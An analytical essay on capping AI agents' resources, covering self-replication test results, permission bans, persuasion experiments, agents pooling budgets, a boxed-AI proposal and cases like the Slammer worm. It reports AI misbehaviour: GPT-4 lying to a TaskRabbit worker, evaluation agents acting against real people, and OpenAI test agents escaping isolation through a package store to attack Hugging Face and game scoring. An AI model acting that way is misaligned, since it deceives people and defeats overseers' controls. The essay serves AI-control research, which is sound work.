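The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers tests of whether models can carry out parts of self-replication, or copying themselves to other computers. Such a copy could run on computing that the owner's meter doesn't cover. The test set, RepliBench, has 20 tasks. The report gives results for 11 of them, covering four stages: obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), obtaining computing, copying the model onto it, and staying there. The full set includes passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing from a cloud provider.

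The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. In the report's latest breakdown, from the third quarter of 2025, the top five models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and did poorly at copying themselves and keeping their access.

These tasks are simplified, and the institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. An agent with an independent 60% chance at each of four stages, for example, would complete all four only about 13% of the time. This is more reassuring about replication than about caps, because an agent that obtains money or computing has already broken an acquisition ban, whether or not it can copy itself, and the models did best at those steps.

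The institute also said that there was not yet evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Its report covers models released up to October 2025, which excludes newer agents such as Opus 5. In August 2026, the institute disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had behaved deceptively and harmfully during its tests (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*). *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that agents in a cyber evaluation acted against real people, beyond the remit of their task. This happened in a small number of runs, and the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access to match what an attacker would have. The incident shows that agents sometimes exceed their task under permissive conditions, but it doesn't measure how often they seek resources.

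An owner can't safely wait for better evidence about whether AI agents are inclined to gain power. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could obtain, enough resources, permissions and abilities to escape human control if something goes wrong. They include ordinary malfunctions among the possible causes, so an agent could escape control without any inclination to gain power.

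### A ban that software can check

The easiest ban to check applies to permissions and leaves no room for judgement. The owner fixes the agent's rights at the start, and the agent can't run any command that adds to them. It can't create accounts or credentials for itself. It also can't pass rights to other programs or receive any from them, since another program could otherwise collect what the agent isn't allowed to.

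In the access matrix, the ban means that neither the agent nor any program it can influence has a command that enters a right. Someone can check this by reading each command once, without working out every sequence in which the commands might run. In the take-grant diagram, no take or grant arrow leads to or from the agent, so a search for a chain of arrows from the agent stops immediately. The agent can then lose rights but not gain them. It can still read a price list or receive a refund, because neither adds a right to the matrix, so the owner needs separate caps on money and computing.

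Meng and colleagues' platform comes close to this. Each run has a single key with fixed permissions, and every service checks the key on every call. The owner can withhold a whole service or allow it with only certain settings. In a run without internet access, the agent tried to direct a test to its own program for recording incoming requests, and the network rules blocked the attempt.

The credentials that Opus 5 found were a different problem because they had been in its environment from the beginning. No command had given it a new right, so the fixed list of rights was wrong before the run started. An owner who wants to rely on fixed rights first has to find everything the agent can already use, including anything people forgot to remove.

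Fixed permissions can make an agent much less useful. Meng and colleagues had Opus 5 improve a small model under different sets of permissions, which they varied for research rather than for safety. The small model initially succeeded in 53 of 300 attempts on a software repair test. Its successes rose to 151 when Opus 5 could change the model's training data, its training settings and the program that runs it, and to 59 when Opus 5 had the same budget but could change only the training data. Each figure comes from a single run, but the difference is large.

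Cutting off internet access seemed to make less difference. On a test of command-line work, the small model began with 28 successes in 267 attempts. After Opus 5 changed only the model's training data, the model had 23 successes when Opus 5 had internet access and 21 when it didn't. Both runs made the model worse, so they don't show how much internet access would help on a job the agent could do well.

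After its incident, the UK AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on agents' internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. It could not resume most evaluation activity until around the beginning of October 2026.

The ban causes a problem when the purchasing agent's only toner supplier closes. The agent can't open an account with another supplier, so the office has no toner until the manager changes the list. The manager could avoid the delay by giving the agent logins for twenty suppliers on the first day, but it would then have all twenty for the whole year, including those it never needs.

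## Can people, institutions and other AI systems supply what the cap withholds?

When the toner supplier closes, the purchasing agent can't open an account with another one, but it can email a colleague in the marketing department and ask her to order some. If she spends €80 on her department's card, the money goes where the agent wanted, even though the agent has gained no rights and the balance on its own card hasn't changed. Outside supply means resources like hers, which people, institutions or other systems use for the agent's ends and which don't count against the agent's cap.

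The formula impact ≤ gain × budget holds only if nothing comes in from outside. If S is the amount of outside supply, the formula becomes

impact ≤ gain × (B + S),

where the gain is now the largest impact that anyone could produce with one unit. The owner chooses the budget B, but S depends on other people and systems, and the owner may never find out how large it was. An agent could obtain outside supply by paying people, by persuading them, by getting its operator to raise the cap, or by cooperating with other AI systems.

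### Paying people

When an agent hires someone, the wage comes out of its budget, so a cap on money limits how much labour it can buy, but not the resources the worker already has. A courier who charges €20 for an errand also has a van, a driving licence and a bank account, and may have a key to the building, but only the €20 appears in the ledger.

Workers can also do things that websites try to stop software from doing. In 2023, OpenAI reported a test in which its model GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot. GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Researchers operated the website for the model, so the test shows little about what GPT-4 could have done alone.

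An owner can allow for this by assuming a higher gain for money spent on people than on staples. To get that gain right, the owner would have to know the most that anyone might do for €20.

### Persuading people

To persuade a person, an agent may need only the tokens it takes to write the messages. The best evidence on how persuasive AI systems are is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026). They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

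In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether the persuader was a person or one of several leading AI models. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table gives the average shift towards the persuader's side, in points, beyond any shift in the control group.

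| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching made them at most slightly more persuasive, and the difference could have been due to chance. In the first two experiments, no individual person's estimated persuasiveness exceeded the AI's average.

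The AI's lead seems to have come from how much it could write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants were bad at telling when a persuader had made things up.

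An owner can cap the length and speed of an agent's messages because both are easy to measure. But the slowed AI was still about as persuasive as a coached champion debater, so such a cap reduces the agent's influence without removing it.

### A trial with real money

Someone who changes their opinion of a policy won't necessarily give something up, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They instructed the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. After a conversation of about ten minutes, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The AI group had 1,528 participants, the canvassers' group had 1,019 and the control group had 341.

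The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p over the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3p. The difference of 14.7p has a 95% confidence interval of 11.3p to 18.1p. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave donated more.

At 21.3p per conversation, an agent would need about 23,500 conversations to raise £5,000. Every conversation uses tokens, so a token budget also limits how much an agent can raise this way. However, people in the trial could give no more than their £1 bonus, while AppcoUK's earlier donors to Save the Children gave an average of about £36.50. The trial therefore doesn't show how much the AI would have raised from people spending their own money.

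There are other reasons not to apply the result directly to a capped agent. The participants were paid volunteers in an online study, giving a small windfall to a charity most had probably heard of. The agent in the office would be asking its owner's colleague for her department's money, and she could check with the owner in person. The canvassers may also have been at a disadvantage in a text chat with strangers, and an agent's messages might have less effect than those of someone the person already trusts.

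The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, after a median of ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation trial, participants got a new £1 bonus, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. So an agent that needed somebody's help for a year would probably have to keep persuading them. But it needs to persuade a donor only once, because it keeps the money even if the donor later loses interest.

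### The bot that people gave money to

Some people have given an AI system much more than £1. Truth Terminal was a chatbot that Andy Ayrey, a New Zealand artist and researcher, ran on the social network X. In July 2024, after an exchange with the bot on X, the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. That October, an anonymous person created a cryptocurrency token called GOAT based on one of the bot's running jokes. The bot promoted the token, and people sent GOAT to its wallet. At the token's peak, the bot's holding was worth more than a million dollars.

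Ayrey trained the bot, reviewed its posts and controlled its wallet, so it couldn't have spent the money without him. The case is therefore weak evidence that an agent could raise and use such sums on its own. The bot was also a novelty, and later chatbots that ask for bitcoin may raise less.

The Truth Terminal case is better evidence about which spending a cap counts. A spending cap at the bot's launch would not have stopped anyone from sending it money. If the cap had been a total budget covering money from any source, the bot could have spent only that amount, however much it received. Ayrey, its creator, could still have spent the rest on the bot's behalf, and a cap on the bot's own payments would not have counted that.

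### When the operator raises the cap

An agent doesn't need help from strangers if it can persuade its own operator to raise the cap. If the manager raises the card's limit from €5,000 to €8,000, the bank will enforce the new limit as strictly as the old one. The agent can't exceed the cap just by wanting to, but the manager can change it. For the bound to hold whatever the agent wants, B has to be the largest amount the manager could be brought to approve.

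Besides the risk that an advanced system will persuade people to loosen its restrictions, Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic pressure to give AI systems more complex, higher-stakes work and wider permissions. A manager whose competitor's agent can approve its own orders has a reason to loosen the rules even if the manager's own agent never asks. Each increase may be sensible at the time, but after three years the limit may bear no relation to the calculation that originally justified it.

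### Refusal, delay and responsibility

Someone who trusts caps could reply that people are a poor source of resources because they usually turn down odd requests from strangers, take days to answer, and can lose their jobs or go to prison if they help with something harmful. But software that sells server time to any buyer with a valid card has none of these drawbacks.

This is a good reason to expect most attempts to fail, but an agent may need only a few to succeed. If 1% of people agree to a request, an agent that emails 10,000 of them gets 100 helpers. Refusal protects the owner much better when a cap also limits the number of messages. At 20 emails a day, the same agent would need 500 days to contact everyone, and somebody would probably complain to the company first.

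Responsibility deters people only if they know that they are helping with something wrong. The colleague who orders the toner has no reason to think so, and the people who sent money to Truth Terminal had none either. An agent could also divide a harmful project into tasks that each look innocent. But banks, cloud providers and large employers have procedures for unusual requests, and staff who can be blamed for ignoring them. That makes institutions harder to exploit than private individuals, though this protection may disappear if an institution's own AI agent answers the emails instead of a person.

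### An operator in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes a way to keep an agent from profiting from its influence over people. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator and communicates with him only by text. The operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If he presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets zero reward for any remaining steps.

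A "myopic" agent tries to maximise only the reward for the current episode. It might be able to persuade the operator to send it money or rent it servers, but he can't do either until he leaves the room. By then the episode's rewards are fixed, so outside power is of no use to the agent.

This works only if the room is well sealed. Cohen and colleagues sketch a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between the layers and a metal cage to block radio signals. If the pressure sensors detect a leak, the computer's memory is erased and the installation explodes. The researchers consider the operator's job much safer than a coal miner's.

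Even with a perfect room, the agent might have false beliefs about its rewards. It learns how they work from experience, and it could conclude that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory rather than the number the operator typed. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the agent's experience fits both beliefs equally well. An agent with the false belief would have a reason to trick the operator into starting something outside the room that later changed the stored number.

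Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent favour world-models that need little memory during an episode. (A world-model is a program that predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will get.) The initial weight of a model is proportional to

β^ℓ,

where ℓ is the number of memory cells the model may use during an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1, a model that needs three more cells than another starts with a thousandth of its weight, other things being equal. A model in which the outside world stands still until the door opens should need fewer cells than one that keeps track of events outside. The agent plans with whichever model is most probable given its experience.

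They call a model benign if its rewards don't depend on anything outside the room that the agent's actions in that episode have caused. They prove that as β approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that the agent will, from some episode onwards, always plan with a benign model. They also prove that it will eventually collect at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes chooses actions for it. The safety result depends on these assumptions:

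1. The true model of the environment is among those the agent considers.
2. Any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one.
3. Nobody has tampered with the computer.

The second assumption is plausible if the room keeps information in, because tracking the outside world as well as the room should take extra memory. Cohen and colleagues offer preliminary evidence, which they don't claim is conclusive, from ten standard test environments for learning agents, where programs that did well in larger environments tended to use bigger networks. The first assumption makes the agent impossible to build as described, since it would have to simulate the entire world along with a huge number of alternatives.

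The theorem also sets no limit on how long "eventually" can take. Only an informal argument covers the episodes before then: the agent would soon learn that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knew enough about the world to make elaborate plans.

BoMAI is not a capped agent in the sense used for the purchasing card. Its sealed room limits outside supply for every goal, but only while the door is shut. Once the operator leaves, he can act on anything he has read, so a plan to have him rent servers the next morning could still work. According to the theorem, BoMAI would eventually see no benefit in such a plan, because it values only the current episode's reward. An agent that wanted the servers for some lasting purpose could use the same room and operator to get them. The proof therefore depends on the designers giving the agent a short-sighted goal, and does not show that the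 limit holds whatever the agent wants.

Cohen and colleagues raise two problems. The agent might threaten to cause damage in the outside world unless the operator rewards it. They reply that it can affect the outside world only through him, so he can defeat the threat by doing nothing when he leaves. The agent might also give him a convincing but wrong answer. They think people can fix this fault by trial and error, for example by asking the agent in the next episode for the best argument against its own proposal. Trial and error may be too risky for a subject like drug design, where people could act on a wrong answer before anybody finds the mistake.

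### Agents that pool their budgets

Agents that share a computer system may not need people's help at all. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, describes what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The testers had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and some of those agents looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly hoping to learn how the test was scored.

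The agents divided up the work. Redwood Research (2026), an AI safety organisation that took part in the investigation and published the report, describes one agent that gave hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed parts of them on. It also had recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that might ruin their own tasks. An agent's last few steps might be worth a great deal to the group even if they were worth nothing to its own task. Some agents set up programs to send information back to the others after their runs had ended. The investigators concluded that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached even with a very long run.

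At the height of the attack, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board quickly joined in, even though they recognised that it was outside their task. One agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. The agents also sometimes got in each other's way.

The investigation had limits too. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 long transcripts to analyse, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, though METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. All the agents came from one company and ran on shared infrastructure, so the incident doesn't show that agents from rival companies would cooperate as readily.

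A cap on each agent does not bound what a group can do. In the invented case from earlier, the dangerous act uses 10 units and does 1,000 units of harm, so the owner limits each agent to 9 units. Two agents that can combine their budgets have 18 units between them. They can perform the dangerous act and eight ordinary ones, for 1,008 units of harm, and neither has exceeded its cap. For n agents with a budget of B each, the formula has to be

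group impact ≤ gain × n × B,

and the gain may itself be higher for a group, because its members can specialise and learn from each other's failures. This differs from the problem of an agent that builds a subagent, since nobody in the group has to build anything. The owner has already supplied the other agents.

### Capping the group

One answer is to give all the agents a single shared budget. If the two agents share 9 units, they can't perform the dangerous act, however they divide the units. But if 1,200 agents share 9 units, each gets less than a hundredth of a unit on average, and most of them would be useless.

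The owner could instead keep the separate budgets and isolate the agents so that they can't combine resources for one act. Isolation would keep every agent below the threshold of 10, but ordinary harm would still add up, since 1,200 agents that each do 9 units of harm would do 10,800 in total. Isolation can also fail. OpenAI's agents got around theirs through a service meant only for installing software. An owner who isn't sure the isolation will hold should calculate the worst case as though the agents shared everything.

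A group cap also needs a rule about who belongs to the group. The simplest rule is to charge all spending to the principal, meaning the person or organisation that the agents work for. If the company has one limit, the toner on the marketing department's card counts towards it, and so does anything its other agents buy. But the company may spend millions of euros a year, so if it stays within that limit, we learn almost nothing about what the purchasing agent has done. Counting more people's spending under one cap misses less outside supply but bounds each agent more loosely. It still misses gifts, because the giver pays for them.

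Charging the right account also helps only if someone checks the bill. METR (2026) reported that an intruder got one of its agents to reveal the key to an account with a model provider and used the account for three weeks. The stolen usage would have cost about $600,000 if METR hadn't been getting it free. METR's staff didn't notice because they often run very large tests and are used to seeing strange errors. A hard limit of $100,000 on the account would have stopped the intruder at or before that amount even if nobody noticed, but it might also have interrupted METR's own work.

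### Checking identities and approving increases

Identity checks help with group caps because they stop one principal from appearing as many. If a cloud provider gives every new customer $50 of free computing, someone with 1,200 accounts can get $60,000 unless the provider links the accounts to one person. Hackenburg and colleagues think login and verification systems will also keep persuasive AI from reaching many of its potential targets. But a check can confirm only that the credentials are valid, and METR's intruder had valid credentials. Someone the agent has hired can also pass a check with their own passport.

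Telling people that they are dealing with an AI may do little to reduce its influence on them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them any less persuasive. The label would still let colleagues know to charge the supplies it uses to the AI's budget.

The obvious safeguard for the operator's own decisions is to have someone else approve any increase in the cap. Suppose a manager wrongly grants one in ten unjustified requests. An agent that makes 20 such requests has an 88% chance of getting at least one granted. If a second manager must agree, and errs independently at the same rate, the chance falls to about 18%. If the agent is also limited to three requests a year, the chance falls to about 3% a year.

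These figures depend on the two managers making their mistakes independently. If both read the same persuasive email, they may well make the same mistake, and the second approval adds little. The second manager should therefore not hear from the agent. She could get a form with the amount, the item and the current stock, and check the stock in the cupboard. This gives the agent little chance to persuade her, but the office will lose out when there is a good reason for the purchase that the form doesn't ask about.

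## How much impact can an agent have with few resources?

The formula impact ≤ gain × budget is useful only when the gain is small, even if nobody raises the purchasing agent's limit or buys anything on its behalf. The €4 fuse shows how large the gain can be. The heat that destroyed the server room came from the electricity supply and from everything in the room that could burn, and the wrong fuse only failed to prevent it.

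### Causes that equal their effects and causes that release them

Halving an agent's budget would halve the harm it could do if every act worked like a falling weight, which produces half as much heat when it falls half as far. Julius Robert Mayer, a German physician, was one of the first people to state the principle of the conservation of energy. In an 1842 paper, he treated what physicists now call energy as a cause and applied the old maxim that a cause equals its effect. It followed that motion and heat must exchange at a fixed rate. According to the encyclopedia entry *Mayer, Julius Robert*, he calculated that a one-kilogram weight falling 365 metres produces enough heat to warm a kilogram of water by one degree. (The modern figure is about 427 metres.)

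In 1876 Mayer published an essay on a different kind of cause, which he called *Auslösung*, or release. The sociologist Gerhard Wagner quotes it in *Zyklos 2*, a yearbook edited by Endreß, Lichtblau and Moebius (2015). Mayer observed that many natural processes begin only when something sets them off, as a spark does with a mixture of hydrogen and oxygen. The spark is usually tiny compared with the explosion, and their sizes have no quantitative relation. The energy of the explosion was already in the gas, and Mayer didn't think the mismatch contradicted his earlier principle, because "cause" means something else here.

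Wagner also describes an 1894 lecture in which the philosopher Wilhelm Windelband said that an explosion has two causes, the chemical nature of the material and the particular spark. Neither follows from the other, and the explosion needs both. Similarly, a cap on an agent's resources limits the triggers it can supply, but doesn't change the surrounding conditions that let a small trigger have a large effect.

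We can't predict the size of an explosion from the spark that sets it off, but we can by measuring the gas. A spark in one litre of the mixture can't release more energy than the litre contains. Mayer's view that release lies outside mathematics because it has no units to count therefore seems too pessimistic. The gain from a trigger can have a limit, but to find it, an agent's owner has to look at what is stored in the agent's surroundings, which may be energy, money, other people's computers or trust.

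Mayer also applied the idea to people, including arsonists and those who roll boulders onto railway lines. If anyone could blow up the planet like a barrel of dynamite, he wrote, there would always be enough people willing to sacrifice their own lives to do it. Suppose one person in a million would. A town of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of containing such a person, but a country of 40 million almost certainly contains one. When many agents are able to set off a disaster, the risk can be high even if nearly all of them have no wish to do so.

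### The Slammer worm

On 25 January 2003, a worm (a program that copies itself from one machine to another) called Slammer began spreading between computers that ran Microsoft's database software. It was 376 bytes long, about the length of a short paragraph. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it infected at least 75,000 machines, and that within 10 minutes it had infected more than 90% of the machines vulnerable to it.

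The worm carried no instructions to damage anything, but its copies sent so much traffic that they overloaded networks. This led to cancelled flights, failed cash machines, and a breakdown of the terminals that emergency operators in Bellevue, Washington, used to enter data.

Nearly all the processors and internet connections that the Slammer worm used to spread belonged to its victims. In their first report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), Moore and colleagues estimated that each copy initially infected about 7 machines a minute, so the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, the first copy alone would have infected about 70 machines in 10 minutes.

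If the owner of the first machine had limited its connection to 1% of its normal speed, the worm would have taken about 14 minutes to infect its first victim instead of about 9 seconds. That victim had no such limit, so the worm would then have spread much as it actually did, about a quarter of an hour later.

The worm's growth slowed after about three minutes because the copies were competing for bandwidth. This limit was in the environment, and the worm did its damage by using up the available bandwidth. Many network operators began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, which was fast for people but far too late to reduce the number of infected machines.

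The attack required more than a 376-byte program, because someone had to find the flaw and write the code. But the security researcher David Litchfield had found the flaw six months earlier, and Microsoft had already released a correction, which the owners of the infected machines hadn't installed. Search can take a lot of work for the first person who does it and almost none for everyone who reads the result. The worm's author also didn't need to be especially careful. Moore and colleagues found two mistakes in the code that chose addresses at random, which limited each copy to part of the internet. This hardly mattered, because thousands of copies started from different points.

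### The false Associated Press tweet

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, the American news agency. They posted a twelve-word message claiming that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. In about three minutes, the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, lost roughly $136 billion in market value. The agency and the White House denied the story, and prices recovered within minutes.

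The same twelve words from an unknown account would probably not have affected the market. The hackers used trust that the agency had built since 1846, and they needed control of the account only long enough to post once. A cap on an agent's messages would do a good deal to restrain an agent that emails strangers for help, but it gives little protection if one message can come from a widely trusted source.

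To calculate a gain from these cases, we have to choose both a resource and a measure of impact. The answers vary enormously.

| Case | Resource used | Impact measured | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 404 bytes, including the addressing data | 75,000 machines infected | About 186 machines per byte |
| Slammer | 1 starting machine | 75,000 machines infected | 75,000 machines per starting machine |
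| False tweet | 1 message | $136 billion off share prices at the lowest point | $136 billion per message |
| False tweet | 1 message | Share prices an hour later | Close to zero |

The last two rows differ because the market reversed most of the effect. Even the last figure leaves out some losses, because people who sold at the bottom lost money to those who bought from them. An owner who measures only the market's total value would miss this transfer, much as Kerviel's bank missed his position by netting one side against the other.

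Each figure comes from a single occasion, so it is only a lower limit on the gain in the formula. Moore and colleagues say that Slammer would probably have done far more harm if it had carried destructive instructions or attacked more popular software.

### Effects that nobody aims at

Small acts can also have large effects in chaotic systems, where tiny differences grow quickly. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry on AI systems that try to avoid side effects, uses the example of a butterfly whose wingbeat leads to a hurricane a year later. If we count every later difference as impact, almost anything an agent does to the air has an enormous impact, however few resources the agent has.

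This is a problem for a penalty on impact, because if every act already gets the maximum penalty, the agent has no reason to avoid causing a hurricane on purpose. An obvious correction is to count only the effects the agent can foresee, but Arbital objects that an agent might then freely release a poison as long as it doesn't know who will be hurt.

A cap on resources faces a similar problem, because its worst case includes a butterfly's wingbeat that happens to change the weather disastrously. One reasonable response is to measure impact in a way that ignores ordinary accidents of this kind, such as by money paid out or machines infected. But the owner can't exclude chaotic effects merely because today's agents can't predict them. Someone who could predict the weather well enough to choose the right wingbeat could use it deliberately, like any other trigger.

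### What does it cost an AI agent to find a flaw?

Smart contracts make it possible to compare cost and harm in the same unit. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds cryptocurrency and pays it out according to fixed rules. If the rules contain a mistake, somebody may be able to take the money.

In December 2025, Anthropic published a study in which AI agents looked for exploitable mistakes in smart contracts on simulated copies of blockchains, so no real money was at risk. The researchers collected 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Together, ten AI models found ways to take money from 207 of them, for simulated proceeds of $550.1 million.

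The researchers then tested models on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each found two flaws, and the simulated proceeds came to $3,694. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, or about $1.22 per contract. That leaves a profit of $218, or $109 per flaw.

Anyone who judged the danger from famous thefts alone would greatly overestimate how much an attack on an ordinary contract is likely to bring in. The agents took an average of nearly $2.7 million from each contract they broke in the collection of known disasters, but an average of only $1.30 from each contract they examined in the unselected set.

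The second test also shows why the gain in the formula can be so much higher than the average return. Over the whole search, each dollar spent brought in about $1.06. But examining only the two flawed contracts would have cost about $2.44 and brought in $3,694, or roughly $1,500 per dollar. Starting with those two contracts was a feasible policy, so a bound that holds for every goal has to use the higher figure. The lower figure is a much better prediction for an agent that doesn't know where the flaws are.

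Anthropic reported a similar gap in April 2026, when it tested a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, on ordinary software. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security. The run that found it cost under $50. But Anthropic had made about a thousand runs, for just under $20,000 in total, and nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. (The other runs weren't all wasted, since they turned up several dozen further findings.)

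These are the costs of finding flaws, so we can't infer from them what it would cost to cause a given amount of harm. Anthropic ran both tests and sells the Claude models used in them, and outsiders would need to repeat the work to check how typical the figures are. Cheap search also helps defenders. In the 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, automated systems found 86% of the flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 68%, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Each repair reduces the damage that a small action can trigger, but only if people install it, which Slammer's victims hadn't done.

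### How many attempts does the cap allow?

Slammer and the tweet are famous because they worked. We don't hear about most worms that fail to spread or most false messages that nobody believes. An agent usually has to search for a trigger, and a cap limits how long it can search. At $1.22 per contract, an agent with $100 could examine 81 of Anthropic's 2,849 contracts. If it chose them at random, it would have only about a 6% chance of including at least one of the two flawed ones.

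Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the cap allows n attempts. The chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p)ⁿ, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table gives this chance for an agent that can make 50 attempts. The last column gives the most attempts the owner could allow while keeping the chance of a success at or below 5%.

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 50 attempts | Attempts allowed for a 5% risk |
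|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 512 |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 51 |
| 1% | 39.5% | 5 |
| 5% | 92.3% | 1 |
| 10% | 99.5% | 0 |

If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, a cap of 50 attempts keeps the risk of at least one success just under 5%. With a better agent that succeeds one time in twenty, the same cap allows a risk of about 92%. To keep the risk at 5%, the owner would have to limit that agent to one attempt, which would probably stop most useful work as well. If the chance per attempt is above 5%, even one attempt exceeds the acceptable risk.

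AI agents' skill has risen quickly on at least one such task. Anthropic's researchers separately examined contracts that attackers had exploited after March 2025, which the models were less likely to have learned about in training. Over about a year, the share that AI agents could break rose from about 2% to about 56%. If an agent tried five such contracts and each attempt were independent, its chance of breaking at least one would have risen from about 10% to about 98%. These contracts all had a flaw, so the figures don't apply to contracts in general, but they show that limiting the number of attempts gives owners little protection when the agent improves.

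A dollar cap on an agent's spending may not fix the number of times it can succeed. Anthropic found that the number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by about 70% over four versions of its Claude models, so the same number of tokens would have produced more than three times as many successful exploits. Falling token prices would further increase the number possible on a fixed dollar budget.

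Assuming that attempts are independent can make the estimated risk too high or too low. Fifty attempts on a lock with no weakness will all fail, however good each one looked in advance. An agent that learns from its failures may do better on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. The owner can avoid assuming independence by adding up the chances of each attempt succeeding. The chance of at least one success can't exceed this total, so if each of 50 attempts has at most a 0.1% chance, the risk is at most 5%. But the owner still needs to know that no attempt's chance exceeds 0.1%.

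The number of attempts an agent makes also depends on what counts as an attempt. If the agent can test its ideas on a private copy of the target, it may fail a thousand times there and use the real system only once. The target's owner would record that one attempt, which would have a high chance of success. Counting the agent's computation as well as its outside actions would catch some of this search, but not search that others have already done. For example, an agent that reads about a flaw in unrepaired software may need just one try.

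A limit on attempts therefore protects less well than the original argument implied. The owner needn't know whether the agent wants to find a trigger, because p can be the chance of success for an agent that tries as hard as it can. But the owner must know how capable the agent is, and check again whenever somebody improves it. Even a well-chosen cap leaves some chance that the agent finds a trigger.

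### Places where losses have a limit

The alternative is to limit what a trigger can release. A smart contract that holds $2,000 can't lose more than $2,000 of its deposits, whether the attacker has spent a dollar or a million and whether the attack was clever or lucky. If each of the agent's acts can cause a loss of at most L, and a cap allows n acts, then

impact ≤ n × L.

This bound holds for every goal and every level of skill. It assumes every act succeeds, so it doesn't require an estimate of p.

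Stock exchanges limit losses by halting trade. American exchanges pause for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. The false tweet moved the index by less than 1%, far too little to trigger a halt. A 7% fall at the time would have erased about $1 trillion, so the limit allows large losses. Prices can also fall further when trading resumes. The main benefit of a halt may be that it gives people time to find out that a story is false before they sell.

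Some losses can be reversed. The office's suppliers could agree to let the manager cancel any order within two days for a €10 fee. If the agent can place 20 orders a day and the manager reviews them every evening, bad orders can cost at most €200 a day in fees. This limit holds only if the manager notices the bad orders in time and the suppliers honour the agreement. When the trading firm Knight Capital's software went wrong in 2012, the exchanges would not cancel most of its mistaken trades. Cancelling an order also recovers only its price, so a refund for the €4 fuse would not pay to rebuild the server room.

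Insurance mostly changes who bears the loss. If the company's policy covers fire damage up to €1 million but requires the company to pay the first €1,000, a fire that does €300,000 of damage costs the company €1,000 and the insurer €299,000. A fire that did €1.5 million of damage would cost the company €501,000, because the policy limits what the insurer pays. The company can therefore be sure its own loss will be small only if it also knows how much damage a fire could do.

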